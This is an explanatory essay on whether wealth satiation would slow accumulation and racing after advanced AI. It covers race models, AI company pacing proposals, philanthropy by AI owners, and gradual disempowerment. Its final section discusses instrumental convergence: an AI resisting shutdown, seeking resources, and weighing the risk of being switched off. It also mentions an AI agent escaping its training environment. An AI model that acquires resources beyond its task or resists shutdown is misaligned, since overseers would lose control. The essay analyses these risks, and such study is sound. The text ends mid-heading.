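Machines could also become so cheap that owning more of them would hardly make anyone richer. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell explains that the number of machine-made goods could grow without limit while their value fell even faster. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives an example of preferences that could produce this result. If *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services, a person's utility is

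10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)).

When there are *K* units of machine-made goods, one more is worth 10*e*^(−*K*), so its value falls quickly as *K* rises. Suppose there is always one unit of human services. People then spend 91% of their money on machine-made goods when there is one unit of them, and 48% when there are five. When there are ten, the owners have ten times as much to sell as when there was one, but they receive only 1% of income. Forethought still expects the workers' share to fall towards zero eventually, because these preferences are only one possibility.

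Computing has followed this pattern for decades. The world has perhaps a trillion times as many transistors as it once had, but it spends a shrinking share of its income on them. Trammell jokes that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, could also mean that computation loses half its value every 18 months because people are running out of uses for it.

AI may have changed this. Patel pointed out in June 2026 that renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips were available. Better AI models had made each chip more useful. A temporary shortage could also raise rental prices, so a few years of prices aren't enough to show whether demand will keep up. Imas calls the number of new uses people will find for computing power "the ultimate question".

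Very cheap machines would discourage owners from accumulating more only if they had run out of uses for them. Someone who wants to explore the universe can explore more of it when rockets cost less. Rivals who each want more robots than the other would also gain nothing by stopping when robots became cheap, because each would still need to keep up.

### Would today's owners keep their property?

Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but he thinks some of those assumptions are absurd. The conclusion requires that humans survive, remain in control and keep most of the capital, and that everyone respects property rights even when one person owns a galaxy. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that expecting a superintelligence to respect such ownership is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.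 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, added that property rights have not survived changes of this size in the past.

Kokotajlo raised similar doubts in his comments on Rudolf's essay. The leaders of an AGI project might decide who gets what, and then being on good terms with them would matter more than having savings. A war over AGI could also wipe out fortunes. Rudolf replied that property rights would probably continue if AI developed gradually, without a sudden reset. He also thought that if property rights collapsed, humans might not survive, because their main advantage over superintelligent machines would be the wealth they already owned.

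People might still want to accumulate even if owners lost their fortunes. If courts stopped protecting shares, people would have less reason to hold them and more reason to control chips, power plants and weapons directly. Insecure property can discourage people from building things that others could seize and encourage them to arm, as in Hirshleifer's model.

AI systems might also end up owning most of the capital. Mowshowitz credits the AI researcher Jan Kulveit with the argument that humans' share of capital would fall to zero, and that they would then lose their ability to use force and their control over the state. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that the shift in ownership could happen without theft, because rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AIs would know sooner than people which ones were worth buying. *Keeping capital is the challenge* similarly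 argues that ordinary investors' savings will keep their value only if those investors can still get reliable information.

The law could forbid AIs to own property, but Mowshowitz thinks that would make it very hard for them to do business. People could instead own the AIs and collect everything they earned, as Trammell and Patel assume. That works only as long as the owners can tell whether their AIs are investing for the owners' benefit, which becomes harder as the AIs become better investors than anyone who might supervise them.

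## Does having enough make AI companies and governments less willing to race?

Suppose two founders are racing to build an AI that will give the winner 1,000,000 units of resources and leave the loser with 1. One founder has a 60% chance of winning, and her rival offers to stop racing and split the prize equally. If she values resources logarithmically (base 10), the whole prize is worth 6 to her, half is worth 5.7, and a single unit is worth 0. Racing is then worth 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, so she takes the deal. If she values resources linearly, she refuses it, because racing gives her 600,000 units on average and the deal gives her only 500,000.

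The hopeful argument about the AI race is that if the gains are vast and each extra unit matters less than the last, a sure share is better than a gamble for everything. The founder with logarithmic preferences would rather have a certain 4,000 units, which is 0.4% of the prize, than race for all of it. She would turn down a guaranteed half only if her chance of winning were above 95%, or above 97% if the prize were a trillion units.

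Her caution depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100,000 units instead of 1, she would race whenever her chance of winning was above 70%.

### Why satisfied rivals may still race

The deal is worth 5.7 to a founder only if her rival keeps it. Suppose that a founder who races alone wins unless a disaster leaves everyone with 1 unit, and that the chance of disaster is 10%. If both race, the chance of disaster is 30%, and if there is no disaster, each is equally likely to win. The table shows what each choice is worth to her if she has logarithmic preferences.

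| | Her rival keeps the deal | Her rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the deal | 5.7 | 0 |
| She races | 5.4 | 2.1 |

If she trusts her rival, she does best by keeping the deal. But she should race if she thinks there is more than a one in eight chance that he will race. He faces the same choice, so he may race just because he suspects that she doubts him. If her preferences were linear, she would race even against a rival she trusted completely, since being the only one to race would bring her 900,000 units on average.

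Having enough therefore makes a deal possible, but does not make it safe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticise the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. They argue that people overestimate the gains from racing and underestimate its dangers, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, each side's choice should depend heavily on what it expects the other to do, as it does in the table.

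Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found some evidence for this. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that was 50% longer. Unsafe steps paid more immediately but raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. People chose unsafe steps about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to take an unsafe step if their opponent had just taken one, and tended to take more when they were behind.

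Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test those last two patterns, and their experiment did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, so the patterns need to be replicated. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### What race models add

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model also includes "enmity" (*e*), which ranges from 0, if a team would be just as happy for its rival to win, to 1, if it thinks a rival's victory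 would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would then have a chance of about *s* − *Δ* of winning a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a chance of *s* of an outcome worth 1 − *e*. The follower holds back only if

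*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* can be at most *Δ*/*e*.

The leader can therefore be careful if it is far ahead or if the follower doesn't much mind losing. The table shows results for the million-unit prize, with a lead of 0.1 and a disaster that leaves everyone with 1 unit.

| Units the winner gives the loser | Enmity (logarithmic) | Chance of disaster (logarithmic) | Chance of disaster (linear) |
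|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 80% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 38% | 89% |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A promise to share a tenth of the prize makes the race much safer when the rivals' preferences are logarithmic and hardly any safer when they are linear. But rivals have to believe the promise while they are still racing, and once the race is over, the winner may be too powerful for anyone to enforce it.

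Rivals who always want more may also hold back if they fear a disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, and if either firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and by 6% when they go only as fast as safety allows. Racing then adds four percentage points of growth, but it leaves both firms worse off if it brings a constant risk of disaster above about 4% a year. One firm might still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh found that the firms always race when the risk is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing at full speed no longer is.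 Firms in this model can therefore hold back even though they always want more profit.

The two models differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and his colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety only once, so a leader that knows a rival is close behind can use that knowledge only to decide how careful it can be and still stay ahead. Openness is useful when teams can respond later, and real companies can change their plans every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide.

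*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to testing whether having enough slows a race. In its model, three AI companies each own a business that survives unless there is a catastrophe, and they compete for an extra prize that goes to the commercial leader. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

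| | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Prize worth three times each company's business | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize worth the same as each company's business | 29 months | 49% |
| No prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule on speed for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Companies with more to lose and less to win slow down, but they still go much faster than they would under a common rule, because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates. If one company slows to the speed the rule would require, its rivals slow only partway, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

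### Races between states

A government that has everything it wants could still lose it to a rival with much more powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will therefore sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage each state from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

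The threat works on both satisfied and greedy states, but only if each can tell how close the other is to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which would make this harder to judge. They also expect a race to leave less time for safety research and to keep the United States and China from cooperating on it. A deal between the two countries might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could afford to compete with the largest companies today, so an agreement among a handful of companies and governments would cover most of the danger for now.

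### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. These caps didn't limit how large OpenAI could become or how fast it could develop AI.

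In December 2024, OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. The following May, chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the new company.

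Altman's explanation is plausible, although it was convenient for investors and employees who stood to gain from the change. Investors can take their money to a competitor that offers unlimited returns, so a company that needs tens of billions of dollars will find a cap hard to keep. Keeping a cap also gets harder as the company grows. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A hundredfold return on that valuation would be $140 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A cap would therefore have to be far below a hundredfold to affect today's investors, who have the most bargaining power.

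### Is it riskier to spend too little?

Leaders of the largest technology companies have said they would rather waste money than fall behind. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than that of investing too much. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta forecast spending a combined total of around $500 billion that year on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets.

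These remarks were meant to reassure shareholders about very large spending, so they may overstate how worried the speakers were. But the reasoning is sound if falling behind would do enough damage, and it applies even more strongly to people who value each extra dollar less than the one before. Suppose an owner can spend a tenth of her wealth to remove a risk of losing half of it. If she values every dollar equally, she should pay when the risk is above 20%. If her utility is logarithmic, the threshold falls to about 15%, because losing half hurts her more than five times as much as losing a tenth. Diminishing marginal utility therefore makes people less willing to gamble for a larger fortune but more willing to pay to protect the one they have. If they think they must race to keep it, they may race harder than people who just want more.

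### The proposals to stop together

In September 2026, several AI leaders said they were willing to slow down. At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed a voluntary pause that OpenAI and its rivals would take together, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive then warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He asked companies to let in independent evaluators, then to agree on common limits with help from democratic governments, and asked those governments to seek an agreement with China. Altman accepted that focusing more on safety would have a downside but thought it would be worth it (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, Bloomberg, 2026).

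OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, and predicts that it won't slow the race.

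On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

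OpenAI wants to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record on a closely related measure and offered to work with OpenAI on shared ones. But he warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which later teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning.

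This is a serious gap, because a company could stay within the limit while its models kept getting more capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, part of its progress would be hidden. Evaluators with access to the whole training process could make that progress harder to hide. Rivals have at least begun to publish figures they used to keep secret, which requires some sacrifice and gives each a little more reason to believe the other.

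Companies may also have selfish reasons to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead gains if everyone stops where they are. But OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, also supported the idea, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader waits while the follower catches up. Both companies could still gain from rules that keep new competitors out.

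### Which motives could wealth satisfy?

More wealth can weaken the desire for money, at least among people whose wants are limited. Basu reports that Anthropic has laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Amodei's stake of about 2% would then be worth around $40 billion, and he has pledged to give most of his wealth away, so it is hard to believe that he races to buy more things for himself. But his company still has to raise money from investors, and even a fund manager with modest wants is paid to earn as much as possible for other people.

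Growth can't create more first places, so it does little to satisfy people who race for standing. But companies can compete to be admired for something other than speed. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

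Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that a company can set a good example from second place.

People who believe their own side is safer may be the hardest to satisfy. If two careful companies each think the other would cause a catastrophe, enmity is close to 1 for both, and offering either company half the profits would hardly change that. Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, money matters less to him than the mission, but the mission also gives him a reason to stay near the front. Evidence that his rivals are careful could change his mind, and outside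 evaluators may be able to provide it.

Governments have a similar problem with national security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* observes that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems, and Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Making the United States and China richer wouldn't remove that fear, since each could spend its new wealth on more powerful AI. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of AI technology to China while cooperating with it on safety. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

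## Would the owners of advanced AI share with everyone else?

The owners of advanced AI could never stop accumulating wealth and still leave everyone else comfortable if growth makes sharing so cheap that slight goodwill is enough, as Bostrom and colleagues hope.

World output is now roughly $115 trillion a year, or $14,000 for each of the 8.2 billion people. The table shows the share of that output needed to give everyone different levels of income, at today's prices and population.

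| Yearly income for everyone | Today's economy | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,650 ($10 a day) | 26% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| $14,000 (today's average output) | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| $40,000 | Impossible | 28% | 2.8% |

In an economy ten times larger, 2.6% of output would give everyone at least $10 a day. Giving everyone an income of $40,000 would still take more than a quarter of output, which is a lot to expect from owners who feel only slight goodwill. The share needed for everyone to live comfortably would become tiny only if the economy grew a hundredfold or more.

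How much an owner gives also depends on what more wealth is worth to her. Suppose she puts 1% as much weight on everyone else's welfare as on her own, and both rise with the logarithm of resources. If she has *W* and gives away *g*, she does best by maximising

ln(*W* − *g*) + 0.01 ln(*g*), which gives *g* = 0.01*W*/1.01.

The owner in this example gives away about 1% of her wealth, however rich she is. If her own wants had a limit, she would give away everything above it, and the share would rise as she got richer. If she valued every extra dollar for herself equally, she would give away a fixed sum, which would be a smaller share of her wealth as it grew. So it helps to know whether people give away a larger share of their wealth as they get richer.

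### What the richest Americans give

By 2023, the 400 richest Americans had given more than $250 billion to charity over their lifetimes, less than 6% of their combined wealth, according to *Forbes* figures cited in ThinkAdvisor's *11 Most Generous Billionaires* (2023). By 2025, the 400 richest had given at least $319 billion and owned $6.6 trillion (Particle.news' *Forbes 400 2025*), so the share was just under 5%.

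Graphic Online reports that 74% of the people on the list had given away less than 5% of their fortunes, the highest proportion since *Forbes* began scoring generosity in 2020. Only eleven had given away 20% or more. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, dropped out of that top group because his fortune grew by $2.4 billion.

A few people do most of the giving. The 25 largest American donors had given $275 billion by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Of the 12 richest Americans, only the investor Warren Buffett had given away more than 10% of his fortune.

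These figures don't look like what we would see if people had reached a limit and were giving away the surplus. But they cover only two years of rising share prices, and donors may take time to increase their giving after sudden gains.

If the world economy grew enough, owners could give everyone a large income by sharing only 5% of theirs. If the economy were a hundred times larger than today's and owners received nearly all the income, 5% of it divided equally among everyone would give each person about $70,000 a year. In an economy ten times larger, each would get about $7,000. Today's donors don't divide their gifts equally, though. ThinkAdvisor lists climate projects, cures for disease and college endowments among their causes, and college endowments do little for poor people in countries like Malawi.

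### Gifts that come late

Lists of living billionaires understate how much the rich give, because the most generous people give away so much that they are no longer rich enough to be included. Chuck Feeney, who co-founded the airport retailer Duty Free Shoppers, gave away about $8 billion, nearly everything he had.

Yearly totals for charitable giving are also misleading. The estate of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid out a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025, seven years after he died, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Counting the whole gift in 2025 makes giving look unusually high that year and lower than it really was in the seven years before.

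MacKenzie Scott, who received Amazon shares in her divorce from Jeff Bezos, has given away about $26 billion and still has nearly $37 billion, because the shares kept rising (Fortune (2026)). She gave $7 billion in 2025. If she keeps giving that much and her remaining wealth earns 7% a year, it will last about seven years. If she gave $2.5 billion a year at the same return, she would never run out.

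In 2010, Buffett and Bill Gates started the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reports that about a quarter of the signers had known donations of less than $1 million over the previous ten years. But many rich people give quietly through their own foundations, where the money can stay for a long time. The largest private foundations in the United States pay out barely more than the 5% a year that the law requires (Cohn, 2026, *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity*).

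Buffett died on 1 December 2026, more than twice as rich as when he made his pledge. Fowler (2026) writes in *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire* that Buffett's children run the four foundations that will receive his fortune of over $150 billion, and that they have until the end of 2034 to give it out. Fowler complains that the gift required no sacrifice from Buffett. Buffett made a similar point in 2010, when he told a reporter that he had "never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip".

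Fowler's complaint is fair as a judgment of how much praise Buffett deserves, but it supports the hopeful argument, which only requires that people give away what they won't miss. The delay in giving is more worrying. A person who leaves her money to charity at death can no longer use it, so the gift is weak evidence of what she would give up while alive. If AI allows people to live for centuries, bequests may come very late or not at all.

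### What AI's owners have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the company's IPO price in November 2026 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Giving that away would leave them with $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. However, Anthropic's stock market filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares yet, so nobody can tell whether they will keep their pledges.

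Anthropic has already put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the board does so, the share set aside will grow as the company gets richer, the opposite of the recent pattern among the 400 richest Americans. But Anthropic owns the fund and has not announced when it will pay out. Divided equally among everyone alive, the $74 billion would be a one-time payment of $9 each.

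Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion more in stock, and the company adds as many as three shares for each one they pledge. Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give. That would raise American giving by about 6% from its 2025 total of $617 billion.

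OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting *The New York Times*). It granted about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its assets. That percentage is a poor measure of the foundation's plans, because the foundation started the year with only $14 million and OpenAI didn't finish its restructuring until October.

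Since then, the foundation has approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI says the foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and helping society withstand the risks of AI. A private foundation of its size would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so it can give more slowly. Nearly all its wealth is also tied up in OpenAI shares.

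### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies spend money on people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling, not only out of kindness. A government funded by taxes on workers gains from building schools, since educated workers earn more. Software companies have offered free meals and laundry to attract engineers they needed.

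If AI does the work, these investments stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Parents may still want a human teacher for their children, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for one, and most families would have no wages to pay for one themselves.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that earns its money from oil can neglect its people and stay rich. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because most of those minerals are still in the ground and the country has suffered terrible wars.

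Drago and Laine also quote a better comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor while the president's circle took the money.

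Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from rulers' fear of revolt. Those who faced a credible threat, as Oman's did, built welfare states to win support. Oil money made this cheap, though it also made it possible for rulers to neglect their people.

Drago and Laine doubt that fear would work as well on the owners of AI. A ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. They seem right about a government whose robots can police a whole country. Until governments have such robots, rulers will need soldiers and police officers, who have families and may refuse to fire on a crowd.

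### Why Norway shared its oil

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is one of the world's richest and happiest countries. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. Spending 3% of the fund a year would come to about $9,000 per person.

Drago and Laine attribute this to the fact that when Norway found oil, it already had a stable democracy, capable officials, working courts, little corruption and a press that watched the government. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They warn that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that building such institutions quickly is hard.

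Norway's success depended more on voters' power over the oil money than on anyone's generosity. A country could treat income from AI similarly, though it would need to tax or own companies that private investors control today.

Rich democracies' heavy spending on pensioners is another reason for hope. Retired people no longer produce much that the state can tax, but they vote, often in large numbers. This fits Drago and Laine's theory, in which votes are one of two reasons the powerful care about people. So the danger is greatest in countries where people lose their economic value and have no vote that counts.

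### When institutions stop depending on people

Votes may not be enough if governments need voters less and less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people cared enough to repeat them. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions could drift away from what people want even if nobody planned it.

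Changes in one institution can speed up changes in another. A company that needs no workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has good reason to pass them. People could still vote, but officials might rely on AI systems to draft laws and run agencies, and few voters would then understand the laws or the agencies well enough to object.

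Even a founder who wants to share her fortune has to do it through companies, courts and governments. If those institutions respond less and less to human wishes, they may stop responding to hers too.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism that nobody has yet observed in full, and it could be slower or weaker than they fear. People could use AI to check on officials, and a parliament that still controls the police can take back powers it has delegated, provided it notices the problem before it loses that control.

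### When a small share is expensive

An owner with no rivals can give away 5% of her income without much regret, but if she is competing with someone who gives nothing, giving away the same 5% could lead her to lose everything. Drago and Laine expect governments to face this problem. If one state taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, it may fall behind a state that lets its companies reinvest the money.

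Suppose two states start with equal capital and earn 30% a year on it. The first reinvests everything, while the second gives 5% of its output to its people and so grows by 28.5% a year. After 20 years, the first has 26% more capital, and after 60 years it has twice as much. If wealth turned into military strength and an advantage counted for as much as it did in the battles of the Second World War (*m* = 3.42 in the earlier contest model), the first state's chance of winning a war would be 69% after 20 years and 91% after 60.

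But keeping everyone comfortable costs a fixed amount rather than a fixed share of output. Suppose the generous state pays the same sum every year, equal to 5% of its output at the start. As its economy grows, that sum soon becomes a trivial share of output, and the state never falls more than about 5% behind its rival. The rival's chance of winning never exceeds 54%.

So even fierce rivals could afford to keep people comfortable if they promised a set standard of living rather than a constant share of everything. Keeping that promise would take the largest share of output at the beginning, when output is lowest. Today, 5% of world output would give each person only about $700 a year, and a government in a close race might put off paying even that. Later it could afford far more, but by then it might not need its people's consent.

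In this example, people contribute nothing to their state's strength, unlike in most wars. New weapons have changed how much rulers need ordinary people. Drago and Laine take a historical example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and it dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI weapons that need no soldiers could concentrate them again, as bronze did, if only a few states and companies can afford the computing power to run them.

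Companies face similar pressure, as OpenAI did when it dropped its cap on investors' returns.

### What people could offer in return

Reputation gives owners some reason to share, especially while they need to recruit staff and win customers. But it works only on owners who want the approval of people who value generosity. *'The man who dies rich dies disgraced'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Peter Thiel has called the Giving Pledge a "fake boomer club". Musk has given away very little without losing investors' support.

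A bargain may be more dependable than the owners' goodwill. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse explore how people with different values could each get most of what they want by trading. The gains from trade can be especially large when one side's wants are limited and the other's aren't.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of ending up in control of 1,000,000 units of resources. Ana needs 1,000 units to have everything she wants, and Ben values every unit equally. They agree in advance that whoever wins, Ana will get 1,000 units and Ben the rest. The deal raises Ana's chance of having everything she wants from 50% to 100%, and raises the amount Ben can expect on average from 500,000 units to 999,000. Both are about twice as well off, even if neither cares about the other.

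But Ana gets her 1,000 units because she has a chance of winning to give up. If that chance were 1%, Ben would still gain from the deal, since his average would rise from 990,000 to 999,000. If it were less than one in a thousand, he would do better to refuse. Someone who owns no shares, has no vote that counts and does no work that anyone needs likewise has too little to offer for the owners to gain from a deal.

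Ben also has to keep his promise after he wins, when Ana may have no way to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could spoil such bargains too. Ben could refuse the fair deal and threaten to destroy what Ana cares about unless she settles for 10 units.

Most people's bargaining power today comes mainly from their work and their votes. A strike can stop a factory or a port, and a majority can pass a tax. Full automation would weaken both kinds of power, so workers would probably get a better deal on sharing AI's gains if they made it before then. The deal would also have to be enforceable even if the owners no longer needed them.

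## Would AI systems themselves accumulate without limit?

An AI system may seek money, computing power and control even if nobody designed it to. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a robot built only to play chess would have reason to acquire more computing power, because that would help it win, and to resist being switched off, because that would stop it from playing. Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. He wrote that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, but that very different goals call for many of the same means. Philosophers call this "instrumental convergence". For example, an AI designed to cure malaria and one designed to prove theorems can both use more computers.

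An AI with an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, always has a use for more resources. It is less obvious that an AI would keep accumulating if it could meet its goal completely.

### Why a goal that can be met may not be enough

Suppose an AI's only goal is for a collection of rare seeds to survive for a century. It can store copies in several seed banks, each with an independent 10% chance of failing.

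| Seed banks | Chance that the collection survives | Gain from the last bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | |
| 2 | 99% | 9 percentage points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |

The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the AI always has a reason to build another bank. It could also buy guards, spare generators and the land around each site. Unlike this AI, a person with bounded preferences has other things to do with her time, so she would soon stop.

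But a small risk can stop the AI from building more. Suppose it has two banks, and there is a 1% chance that building a third would alarm people so much that they would switch the AI off and the seeds would die. Building the third bank would then lower the collection's chance of survival from 99% to 98.9%, so the AI doesn't build it, though it would if the risk fell below about 0.9%. An AI that wanted as many seed banks as possible would build the third one even if the risk were 30%. Bounded goals therefore make an AI much easier to deter, as long as people can still switch it off.

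### What the power-seeking theorem proves

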